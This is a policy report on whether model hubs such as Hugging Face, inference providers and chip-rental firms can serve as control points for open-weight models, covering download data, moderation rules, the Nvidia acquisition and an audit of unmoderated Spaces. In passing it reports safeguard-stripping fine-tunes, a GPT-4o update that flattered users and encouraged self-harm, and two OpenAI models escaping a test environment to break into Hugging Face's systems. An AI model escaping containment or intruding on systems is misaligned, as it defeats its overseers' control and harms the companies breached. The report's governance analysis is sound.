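# Model hubs and inference providers as control points for open-weight models

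## How an open-weight model reaches its users, and what makes a control point

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large language model, and anyone who has them and the code to run them can use the model without asking permission. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard for the term: the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Because developers usually keep their training data and code private, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts most open foundation models as open-weight rather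 than open-source.

A developer cannot recall weights once they are published, so a government that wants a say in how people use them has an interest in the companies between developer and user: sites that store the files, firms that run the models for paying customers, and firms that rent out chips. This report calls them hosts, a term that covers any company that stores, serves or runs a model, whether or not it made the model. Whether governments can govern open-weight models through hosts depends on how much of the traffic hosts still carry and how reliably they can act on it. Both depend on what each kind of host handles.

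### From upload to answer

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a convenient model to follow. OpenAI released it in August 2025 together with a smaller version, its first open weights since GPT-2, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that OpenAI offered the model for download on Hugging Face and, at the same time, through Microsoft's cloud service Azure AI Foundry. OpenAI is the publisher here, the party that releases the weights. Until the upload, it decided everything, including whether to release the model at all. Afterwards, it could still edit its own page or delete its own files, but it could not control copies held by others.

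A model hub is a site that stores models for others to find and download. Hugging Face is the largest; Civitai specialises in image generation, and ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, treat uploading by third parties as the key feature of such sites, so a hub holds many models that its staff did not choose. The hub can see which account uploaded a model, the files themselves, the description, and each download request. It can delete the model or make it harder to find in search. It can also turn on gated access, which requires users to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading. The hub cannot see what happens to a copy after it is downloaded.

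Other people then alter the model and upload their versions, called derivative models, to the hub. Training from scratch costs so much that few organisations do it, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes how everybody else starts from a published checkpoint, a saved set of weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. It can change all the weights, or leave them frozen and train a small add-on file called an adapter (LoRA is the best-known method), which works properly only with the exact base version it was trained on. If a hub deletes a harmful adapter, the base model is still available. If it deletes the base model instead, people who already have a copy can keep using it and need only the much smaller adapter file.

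Quantisation produces another kind of derivative. It stores the weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but loses some quality. People can make all these derivatives without the publisher knowing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions.

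The easy way to use gpt-oss-120b, or one of its derivatives, is to pay an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. The user sends a prompt over the internet and gets back a reply, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider knows which model is running and which account sent each prompt, and every prompt and reply passes through its systems. It can filter requests, close an account or stop offering the model.

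An inference provider is rarely the only seller of an open-weight model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) studied a market in which competing providers sell the same open-weight model with different quality, speed, availability and price, and its routing system moved live traffic from an expensive provider to a much cheaper one. The paper is about choosing a provider well, but a customer turned away by one provider could switch to another in the same way.

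A user can also rent GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and run whatever software they choose on them. The rental firm sees the customer's account, the payment, and how many chips ran for how long. It can cut the machine off, but it does not ordinarily look at what the customer has installed.

Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on machines that the user rents or owns. The central program for owned machines is llama.cpp, which *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studies in detail. The program began in March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov got Meta's LLaMA model to run on ordinary processors. To produce each new piece of text, a computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor, which for many home users takes longer than the arithmetic. Quantising the weights to four bits made a 7-billion-parameter model small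 enough for ordinary memory, though larger models need far more.

The user, or someone else, downloads the weights from a hub and runs a script to convert them to GGUF, a file format that stores the weights with the information a program needs to interpret them. llama.cpp loads the file and generates text. Ollama and LM Studio provide easier interfaces to the same software. Once the model is running locally, no outside company can see or refuse the user's prompts.

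### The closed model

A closed model has none of these branches. Its developer keeps the weights, and users send requests to machines that the developer or its contractual partner runs, so whoever runs the machines can refuse any request.

Casper and colleagues give an example of what this permits. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected model and asked people to switch, but the old copies would have kept working.

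The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, ban people, and place filters around the model that block dangerous requests. Clever prompts get past the safeguards of both open and closed models, but the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for everyone on the day it learns of it. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can run it without the filters.

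Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that open weights "unbundle control". One company trains and releases the model. A hub decides what to display about the model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files, and what access restrictions to offer. A product builder decides what data and tools the model can access. Buytaert wants the law to make each of them responsible for the decisions it controls, which for distributors means vouching for a file's origin and integrity. This is a sensible way to divide blame, but it doesn't show that regulating any one of these actors would change what determined users can do. Showing that requires a stronger notion of control.

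### Four conditions

A control point is an intermediary that handles enough activity for rules placed on it to change what users can do. The idea is older than open-weight models. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examined when the law should impose liability on private parties who can disrupt other people's misconduct by refusing to cooperate.

Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, asked a similar question about the internet. He divided data's path into five phases: the source, the source's internet provider, the networks in the middle, the recipient's provider, and the recipient. His example was a Pennsylvania law that let the state make internet providers block residents' access to illegal pornography. Earlier efforts had mainly targeted the sources, who were often scattered individuals and hard to pressure. Zittrain argued that the phase at which a government intervenes is among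 the most important influences on how well the intervention works. Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, asked who directly controls how the internet works, what options those actors have, and how others can influence them.

For open-weight models the question divides into four conditions. They are this reference's own way of ordering it and have no standing in law.

1. Coverage: most of the activity that the rule is aimed at passes through the intermediary.
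2. Recognition: the intermediary can tell what it should stop from what it should let through.
3. Durability: people cannot easily undo the stop by going elsewhere.
4. Legal reach: some government with the will to make the rule can enforce it against the intermediary.

All four come in degrees, and two of them need care. Coverage has to refer to the activity that worries the government. A hub might carry 90% of all downloads but very few of those by criminals, if criminals have learned to go elsewhere. Durability depends on what "easily" means, and a fair reading is that getting around the control must take enough money, time or skill that most of the people in question give up. A rule that stops bored teenagers but not a foreign intelligence service may still be worth having, though its supporters should say which of the two it is meant to stop.

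Legal reach is on the list because companies may not always cooperate voluntarily. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty techniques for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules while a model is in use. Fifteen already have a technical basis that large providers run commercially. This holds only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to moderate capabilities.

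The closest precedent for the list comes from work on chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that computing power suits regulation because governments can detect it, measure it and exclude people from it, and because very few firms make the hardware. They contrasted chips with trained models, which are much harder to restrict because people can share them easily. Model hubs store trained models, so by this comparison they start at a disadvantage as control points.

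### A shelf and a landlord

Suppose someone trains the refusals out of gpt-oss-120b and uploads the result to Hugging Face. The hub has good coverage of model distribution, and Gorwa and Veale described it as a potential "chokepoint" as early as 2024. It is less reliable at recognising such models. If the uploader has labelled the model "uncensored", staff can identify it from the label. Otherwise they must run and test it, and the results may be inconclusive because a model is a tool as well as a piece of content. For example, Gorwa and Veale discuss a language model trained on hateful forum posts, which can help a researcher detect abuse and help someone else produce it.

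Hubs do worst on durability, because anyone who has the file can keep it and upload it again under another name or to another site. Gorwa and Veale listed eleven such sites as of November 2023. Nine were at least partly American, so the US government had good legal reach over them. One was in Hong Kong. The last, Shoggoth Systems, was a peer-to-peer network with no content policy and no jurisdiction that they could identify. A hub is therefore a fair control point for a recognisable file that few people have copied, but a poor one for a famous model that has been downloaded millions of times.

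If a customer copies the same altered model onto eight rented chips, the cloud company renting them out never sees the file. The company's coverage is partial, because it serves only users who neither own suitable hardware nor buy answers from an inference provider. It also has almost no way to recognize the model, because the bill for running it looks like the bill for running any other model, or for much ordinary scientific computing.

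A know-your-customer rule would require a host to verify who its customers are. This would help a government that has a list of people it wants to keep away from chips, but not one that objects to the model. Ansari points out that customer checks are also harder to apply to the use of models, because they were proposed with training in mind. In training, a few large, identifiable customers book long jobs, whereas the use of models involves large numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs.

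A firm that rents out chips has one advantage over a hub: it can stop a model that is already running, because the model runs on its machines. Deleting a file from a hub doesn't affect running copies. But the customer still has a copy of the weights and can rent from another firm, so the advantage depends on whether other firms would refuse too.

### Getting a model and using it

A model hub controls how people get a model, while an inference provider, to the extent that it controls anything, controls how they use it. A hub's control over a person ends once they download the model. If gated access turns away someone who has no other source, that person never gets the model, but if it approves the wrong person, the hub can't take the model back. A provider can refuse service at any request, so it can still close an account if it discovers misuse after granting access.

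Control over downloading a model and control over running it do not substitute for each other. An inference provider's customers use a model without downloading it, so a hub's gate does not restrict them once the provider has a copy. People who run a model at home with llama.cpp acquire it once and then use it without an inference provider. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* gives the example of the United States government, which can run gpt-oss in classified environments with no outside connection and without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI. A company may also have both kinds of control. Hugging Face stores models for download and sells a service that runs them on its own infrastructure, and the law could treat it quite differently in the two roles.

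Home use clearly weakens control over use, but its effect on control over acquisition is less obvious, because home users still have to get models from somewhere. Lee and colleagues find that they mostly use tools that Hugging Face has helped to build, including the conversion script and a feature that loads models into llama.cpp directly from the hub. The founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026. The study draws on 7,681 accepted code contributions and on public statements by the companies involved, which are good evidence about who builds the tools but weaker evidence about how many users would stop using them if the hub imposed restrictions. llama.cpp remains open-source, so anyone may copy it and change it to load models from a different site.

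Because of this split, a hub's share of downloads is a poor measure of its share of use. Downloads count acquisitions, and only roughly, since an automated system may fetch the same file every night. A single download by an inference provider can also serve all of its customers.

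## How much open-weight distribution passes through Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a useful control point over downloads only if most of the downloads that worry a government happen there. The hub is certainly large. In its Spring 2026 report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, cited more than 18 million users and 3 million models in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia, a chipmaker, has agreed to buy the hub.

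Calculating Hugging Face's share of open-weight distribution requires knowing how often people get open weights elsewhere, and nobody appears to have published that count. The closest evidence is in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), who call Hugging Face the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models. They had its complete download logs, but those logs cover only one site. They found few other sources on how much people use open models, and considered few of those reliable.

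### Five years of download logs

The weekly logs run from June 2020, when Hugging Face started recording downloads, to August 2025. Outsiders can see only the past 30 days for each model. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, which helps explain their access and is a reason for caution when they describe the hub's importance. The team counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the traffic.

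More than a million models share the other 2.4% of downloads, roughly 50 million. That share is negligible in a study of market power, but it may be the part that matters to a government worried about a model that a few dozen people want to misuse.

The team measured concentration with two standard tools from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) squares each developer's market share and adds up the results. A market with a single developer scores 1, and a market where ten developers each have a tenth scores 0.1. Because of the squaring, the index mostly reflects the largest developers. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every developer has the same share, to 1, when one has everything, and it reflects small developers as well as large ones.

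Downloads became less concentrated among developers and countries, then began to concentrate again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers for over 90%. The HHI concentration scores for developers and for countries were between 0.3 and 0.6 at the start of 2021. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of hobbyists began training adapters for it. Concentration dropped steeply, especially in early 2024, and the share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from a fifth to more than half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together accounted for 14% of downloads of recent models.

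These results describe how downloads divide among publishers on Hugging Face, and they would look the same whether the hub carried 30% or 95% of the world's open-weight traffic. They do show whom a government could regulate instead of the hub. In 2021 it could have reached about half the market by talking to three American companies. That would no longer work, because among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, unaffiliated individual users accounted for 33.8% of downloads, international or online groups for 23.8%, China for 17.1% and the United States for 15.8%. The country figures leave out the individual users, whose locations the researchers chose not to record, for privacy. Hugging Face is the one company that deals with all of these publishers.

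Some of the busiest accounts train no models of their own. Groups such as lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community quantise or repackage other people's models so that they run on ordinary machines, and these three accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. A duty on the hub would cover such groups, which a duty only on the developers of base models would miss.

Hugging Face's own report gives China a much higher share, 41% of downloads over the past year, which is more than any other country. It says China has overtaken the United States but gives no American percentage. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, repeated the 41% figure in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. Growth may explain part of the gap between 17.1% and 41%, but method probably explains a good deal too. When a volunteer uploads a quantised copy of a Qwen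 model, a study can credit its downloads to either the volunteer or Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues regard both choices as valid, and their 17.1% evidently credits the uploader. The choice makes a large difference because the hub has more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, and Hugging Face does not explain which one it made.

The company's report also attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models. This looks like a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give the same figure for 2,875 models, which they collected by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Even so, 2,875 models are only about 0.15% of the hub, and a company could afford to have staff examine every one. In theory, this makes the hub attractive as a control point, since checking relatively few models would cover about half of all downloads.

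Much of that traffic is harmless. One of the most downloaded models of all time is bert-base-uncased, an old Google model that turns text into numbers for search and classification. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer. The average size was much higher, at 20.8 billion parameters, because a minority of users downloaded very large models. Among the popular models that the team examined by hand, text generators made up only about a fifth of 2025 downloads. So even an exact figure for Hugging Face's share of all downloads would mostly describe small tools that no government wants to stop. There is no separate estimate for capable language models or for models with their safeguards removed.

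Hugging Face also does not use most of the control it has over this traffic. Gated models accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025.

### What a download count leaves out

Automated downloads inflate the counts. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its automated tests run, although hardly anyone uses that model otherwise. The limit of one download per user per day prevents the worst inflation, but a nightly test can still add 365 downloads a year. Longpre and colleagues found that old models had implausibly high counts as a result, so for most of their analysis they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

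According to Hugging Face's report, engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. This is a problem for anyone who wants to govern through the hub, because if staff take two months to decide whether a model is acceptable, most of the people who wanted it will already have it.

Other gaps make the count too low. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines. People also pass files to each other, or get them from other hubs and peer-to-peer networks. The largest omission is probably use through inference providers, because most people use language models through cloud services, as Lee and colleagues note at the start of their study of llama.cpp. Longpre and colleagues considered filling the gap with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers. They decided against it because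 its users and its selection of models are limited, and its figures favour models that have no other paid service.

The logs also omit some activity on Hugging Face. They cover only models that were still public when the team collected the data, so if the hub or the publisher took down a model in 2023, its earlier downloads are missing too. This barely affects a ranking of developers, but it means the best dataset on the hub contains nothing about the models the hub had removed. Private repositories are also missing, and they may hold a great deal. According to The Next Web, users added 3,835 terabytes of public and private material to the hub in one week of summer 2026, up from 609 terabytes a week at the end of December.

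Longpre and colleagues recommend their data for broad trends and relative popularity, and warn against treating it as a precise measure of concentration. Most developers outside China probably get new open models from Hugging Face, either directly or through someone who downloaded them there, but any percentage would be a guess.

### Home users and the hub's software

Lee and colleagues argue that even people who run models at home depend on Hugging Face, through the conversion script and direct loading that the company helped build for llama.cpp. Someone who follows the usual instructions will find a model on Hugging Face, convert it according to Hugging Face's conventions and load it with a command that looks there by default. Since February 2026 the company has also employed llama.cpp's core maintainers. Lee and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face is approaching what the sociologist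 Michel Callon called an "obligatory passage point", one that others must go through to get what they want.

The researchers sorted llama.cpp's accepted code changes from March 2023 to March 2026 by the part of the program each one altered, and traced contributors' employers from email addresses and profiles. llama.cpp now supports 104 families of models, and a new family usually needs new code. The companies that make the models seldom write it. Among the 69 families with at least five changes, the median number contributed by the model's owner was zero, and owners did 6.7% of the work overall. The core maintainers did 34.4%, and people whose employer the researchers could not identify did 30.2%. Individual volunteers' share of all changes fell from about 65% in the early months to about 30% in 2026. How soon a new model can run on a home computer therefore depends quite heavily on people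 Hugging Face pays.

"Obligatory" is still too strong a word. Anyone may change llama.cpp to load from another site, and Ollama has its own registry of models, as the study mentions, so its users may never visit Hugging Face.

Defaults still matter because most people don't change them. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, from the consultancy noze, points out another default: Hugging Face's software library has the hub's address written into it, so programs that use the library connect to the hub unless someone changes the address. Such defaults will keep casual users on the hub and subject to its rules, but a determined user can get around them within a few minutes.

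Hugging Face could probably tell from its own records how many home users keep the defaults, and a study proposed by Lee and colleagues could obtain that information. They want the US Federal Trade Commission to document how loading from Hugging Face gets built into the default settings of local software. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to provide information for such a study, and it has already used this power to examine partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The proposal is aimed at competition, but the study would also supply much of the missing data on what share of open-weight distribution passes through Hugging Face.

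### Nvidia's agreement to buy the hub

Until 2026, Hugging Face avoided belonging to any one company. Its investors in 2023 included Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and IBM, several of which compete directly. It later turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Lee and colleagues, who do not discuss the later sale, thought the refusal made commercial sense because the hub's power came from being neutral enough for rivals to share.

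On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Some of Nvidia's largest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are designing their own chips, and Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) said that if competition makes models and cloud computing cheaper, more of the money in AI goes to chipmakers. If this is right, Nvidia wants as many people as possible to run open models, so it would have a strong reason to keep the hub busy and little reason to restrict what is on it.

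Huang promised in the announcement that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder. He also said developers would still choose their own models, clouds, inference providers and chips, and would not need Nvidia hardware to build on the hub or deploy through it. Delangue told CNBC that he would run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team", DW reported. He had earlier called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", a remark repeated in HotHardware's *It's Official*.

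As noze observes, Nvidia made these commitments in a blog post. They bind the company much less than a court order or a merger condition would. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), Huang, who wrote the post, left as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December. Delangue said the changes had not derailed the plan.

An owner could also keep all of these promises and still favor itself in how it runs the hub. Lee and colleagues describe how this can happen with Vulkan, a standard that lets programs use graphics chips from any manufacturer. Nvidia went from contributing almost nothing to llama.cpp's Vulkan code to making about half of all changes by 2026. One of its engineers added support for a feature that exists only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor promptly asked whether a version for other hardware could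 follow. Nobody had to buy an Nvidia chip to use the shared code, but it now worked better for those who had one. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will also employ the maintainers who review llama.cpp's support for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Huawei.

On 28 October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US Justice Department was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the hub to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not the questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

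The US Justice Department's questions about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face are part of a broader investigation of the company that began under President Biden. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, adds that the department has also looked at Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. As with Hugging Face, users worried about losing access, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. Such investigations can last years and need not lead to a lawsuit. As of 4 December 2026, the Hugging Face purchase still needed regulators' clearance, and Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

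### Public control and private control

The Justice Department's reported question is close to the one a regulator of open-weight models would ask, though the two would hope for different answers. A company that controls a fundamental distribution point is a problem for competition, but it makes dangerous models easier to restrict because a single order to the company takes effect across its whole site.

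Regulating open-weight models through Hugging Face has some merit. Most new models come from volunteers, online groups and Chinese companies, so the alternative is for the government to pursue thousands of publishers, many outside its jurisdiction. A large owner could also pay for more checking than Hugging Face can afford on revenue of roughly $150 million a year, and Huang listed safety and model evaluation in his announcement among the things Nvidia could improve. Nvidia also probably has more to lose than Hugging Face from a dispute with the US government.

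Concentration gives the government influence over open-weight distribution only if the company cooperates or the law compels it to. The hub's owner can use the same influence at any time, for its own reasons and without telling anyone, for example by changing how search results are ranked or which chips get support first. None of Huang's promises covers what the hub will do when a government asks it to take a model down. Delangue argues that governments should regulate applications and paid services but not weights. He compares weights to steel, since nobody asks a steel mill to guarantee that its output will never go into something dangerous. The Next Web calls this argument self-serving because his company distributes the weights, and the argument also suggests that the hub would be reluctant to help. Relying on a single hub also concentrates the security risk. In July 2026 two OpenAI models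 escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

Public and private interests could first conflict over Chinese models. Washington is debating whether to restrict access to them on national security grounds, while Huang has promised to support models from every builder. By Hugging Face's own figures, the site would lose around two-fifths of its downloads if it were ordered to remove Chinese models. Such an order would be simple to issue and fairly simple to enforce, because the site has a single owner. But it would also give millions of users a reason to find other sources, so the hub would handle a smaller share of traffic the next time a government wanted something removed. Nvidia could also reduce that share without any government's involvement, if AMD or Google came to believe that it was favouring its own chips and moved their models to another site.

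## What hubs forbid and whether they can recognise it

An order to remove a certain kind of model from Hugging Face would work only if the company's staff could tell which of its millions of models the order covered. Hugging Face already has rules about what people may upload, and its trouble applying them is good evidence of how well a hub can recognise harmful models.

### Hugging Face's rules

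Gorwa and Veale recount that Hugging Face's first content policy, in August 2022, set rules for comments and discussions, but the company only asked for feedback about models. It extended the rules to models in June 2023. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that models are harder to moderate than static content because staff have to foresee what people might do with them. The company also made consent the policy's central value.

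The current version is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found it still in place in August 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, the banned content includes hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, other people's private information, all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content created without explicit consent. The rules on computer security, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, ban content "designed to" damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to" generate malicious code.

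Some of these rules are easy to apply, such as the ban on cryptomining, which the company can detect on its own machines. Rules that use the phrases "designed to" and "attempts to" are harder to apply because they depend on a model's purpose, and often the only evidence of that purpose is what the uploader has written about the model.

Before uploading a model, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says Hugging Face added this duty after the regulator warned that Australians were misusing models from the hub to make such material, including depictions of real children. If the company learns of a breach, it has to enforce its terms or risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. This duty makes the uploader, who knows the model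 best, the first to judge its risk. It will probably make careful developers more careful, but somebody who builds a model for abuse will not report it.

For everything else, Hugging Face relies heavily on reports. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a model gives a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other), and the site then opens a public discussion. This suits an argument about a biased dataset, but it is much less suitable for a woman who has found a model of her face, since anyone could read her complaint.

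Hugging Face has ample power to act on a report. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove any content at any time, at its sole discretion. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also lists milder measures: the company can make a model less visible, or ask the uploader to restrict access to it or make it private. Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. In copyright cases the uploader can file a counter-notice, after which the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action.

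### Civitai and GitHub

Civitai, the hub for image generators, started with almost no moderation and with terms of service that its staff said they had copied. Gorwa and Veale report that by late 2023 it had banned sexual images of real people and required any other depiction of them to meet a "conservative high school dress code". Amazon's image-recognition software checked every uploaded picture. A human moderator also reviewed new images made with a model if its uploader had marked it as representing a real person or a minor, so uploaders could avoid this review by not marking the model.

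Civitai later banned all models of real people under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The new rule is easier to apply because moderators only have to recognise that a model depicts a real person, such as an actress, without predicting whether someone will use it for fan art or pornography. However, it also excludes models that people would have used only for fan art.

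GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, also hosts many AI models. It leaves much everyday moderation to project owners, who can lock discussions and block users. GitHub's site-wide rules banned sexually obscene content in 2023, but that autumn Gorwa and Veale still found several copies of DeepNude, a program that makes fake nude images from photographs of women, on the site.

The first draft of GitHub's rule on hacking tools would have covered any malware that supported ongoing attacks. Security researchers objected, because they routinely publish working attack code so that others can test their defences. The final rule focuses on cases where attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware during an attack. GitHub can look for that in its own traffic without deciding what a tool is for. A model hub has no similar way to detect misuse of the weights it stores, because people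 run them elsewhere.

### Content and tool

Hubs took their moderation methods from sites that host text, pictures and video, where a moderator can judge an item by looking at it. Gorwa and Veale argue that these methods do not work well for a model, because a model is both a piece of content and an open-ended tool.

A model contains content in the sense that people can extract some of its training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, an early open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a model readily reproduces an illegal document, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the document. Models can also produce material that was in no single source, which Gorwa and Veale call semantic reconstruction. Examples include a recording of a real person's voice saying new words, or a biography that combines facts from a work profile with posts in an online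 queer community. A hub usually cannot see the training data, and even if it could, it might not notice the problem until the model had combined the information.

Judging a model as a tool raises a different difficulty, because moderators have to choose what to judge it by. They can judge it by its maker's intent, which often takes little effort to infer from the title and description, but anyone can write an innocent description. They can wait for proof that people have misused it, but misuse generally happens after download, so someone else has to report it. Or they can judge it by its capabilities, which takes expertise and testing. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

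Moderators cannot tell how a model will be used by inspecting the billions of numbers in its file. Automatic scanning does work for a different danger, malicious code that could attack the computer of whoever downloads the model. According to eSafety's guide to Hugging Face, the company Protect AI scans the hub's models for such code. A model that passes this scan can still write malware on request.

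### Licences, gates, filters and public debate

Gorwa and Veale examine four ways hubs have tried to moderate models. One is through licences. Hugging Face has promoted a family of licences called OpenRAIL, which withdraw permission from anyone who uses a model for listed purposes, such as predicting criminality or making undeclared realistic images of people. The share of models on the hub with such a licence rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. But someone has to enforce these licences, and publishers seldom have a reason to pursue strangers. If the hub does it instead, staff must decide what counts as "realistic" under dozens of differently worded licences. Gorwa and Veale conclude that this is just a more expensive and less consistent kind of content moderation. Enforcement can also be politically contentious. Hugging Face cited a licence's ban on "political activities"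 when it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. A hub would have little to enforce for gpt-oss-120b, because its Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict what people use the model for.

Hubs can also make a model harder to get by requiring an account, switching off the demonstration on the model's page, or gating access. On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether to gate a model, and gating is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. If the uploader turns it on, requests are approved automatically by default, so anyone who shares a username and email address gets the files at once. Uploaders can ask for more information, such as a country or an intended use, and can approve each person by hand. Gorwa and Veale note that hubs did not verify contact details, and suggest that such a gate may be "friction theatre". Manual approval is a real obstacle, but it depends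 on the uploader having the time and the desire to check strangers. A company like Meta might have both, but a volunteer who has just trained a model to stop refusing requests probably has neither.

Automated filters are the third remedy. A filter can block certain words in a prompt or check an image before the user sees it, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. Filters also make many mistakes. Social media companies catch known illegal images by matching them against a database, but a generator's images are new each time, so the filter has to classify them, which is much less reliable. Civitai's users complained that its filters removed harmless models and missed some that depicted children. A hub could match model files against a list of banned ones, but quantising a model changes its file so that it no longer matches.

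Hubs can also debate their rules in public. GitHub published a draft of its malware rule, and Hugging Face's executives argued publicly with the maker of GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful forum posts. This improves the rules, but no company can hold a public debate about each of several million models. Most of the people who take part are developers, while people harmed by a deepfake model may never have heard of the site that hosts it.

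Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs publish templates for "evidence packs", which would set out what a complainant has to show about a model's capabilities or its misuse. Outside experts could then do part of the testing, and the hub would check their work instead of starting from nothing. They also suggest searching model descriptions for keywords and paying staff to look for problematic models. These measures would help most where someone is already motivated to investigate.

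### The audit of Spaces

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, did such an investigation in the summer of 2026. It looked mainly at Spaces, small web applications on Hugging Face that let visitors use a model in a browser. The hub had 1.5 million of them in July 2026. Hugging Face has to guess what people will later do with a file it stores, but requests to a Space arrive on its own machines, so in principle software could judge each one. A request to undress the woman in a photograph is much easier to recognise than a model that might be used to do so.

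Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) describe three tests in *Unmoderated by Design*. On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each. They used a language model to search the source code of those that produced images or video for any moderation. About 3% of these Spaces checked the output, typically with a filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion. None checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

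The researchers then gave nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine did so. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

AI Forensics put up its own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each prompt and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A model classified these, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the submissions, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Of the people in those pictures, 95% were women. Minors were the target of 6.7% of the sexual requests,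 or about 53 in the week. Only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable.

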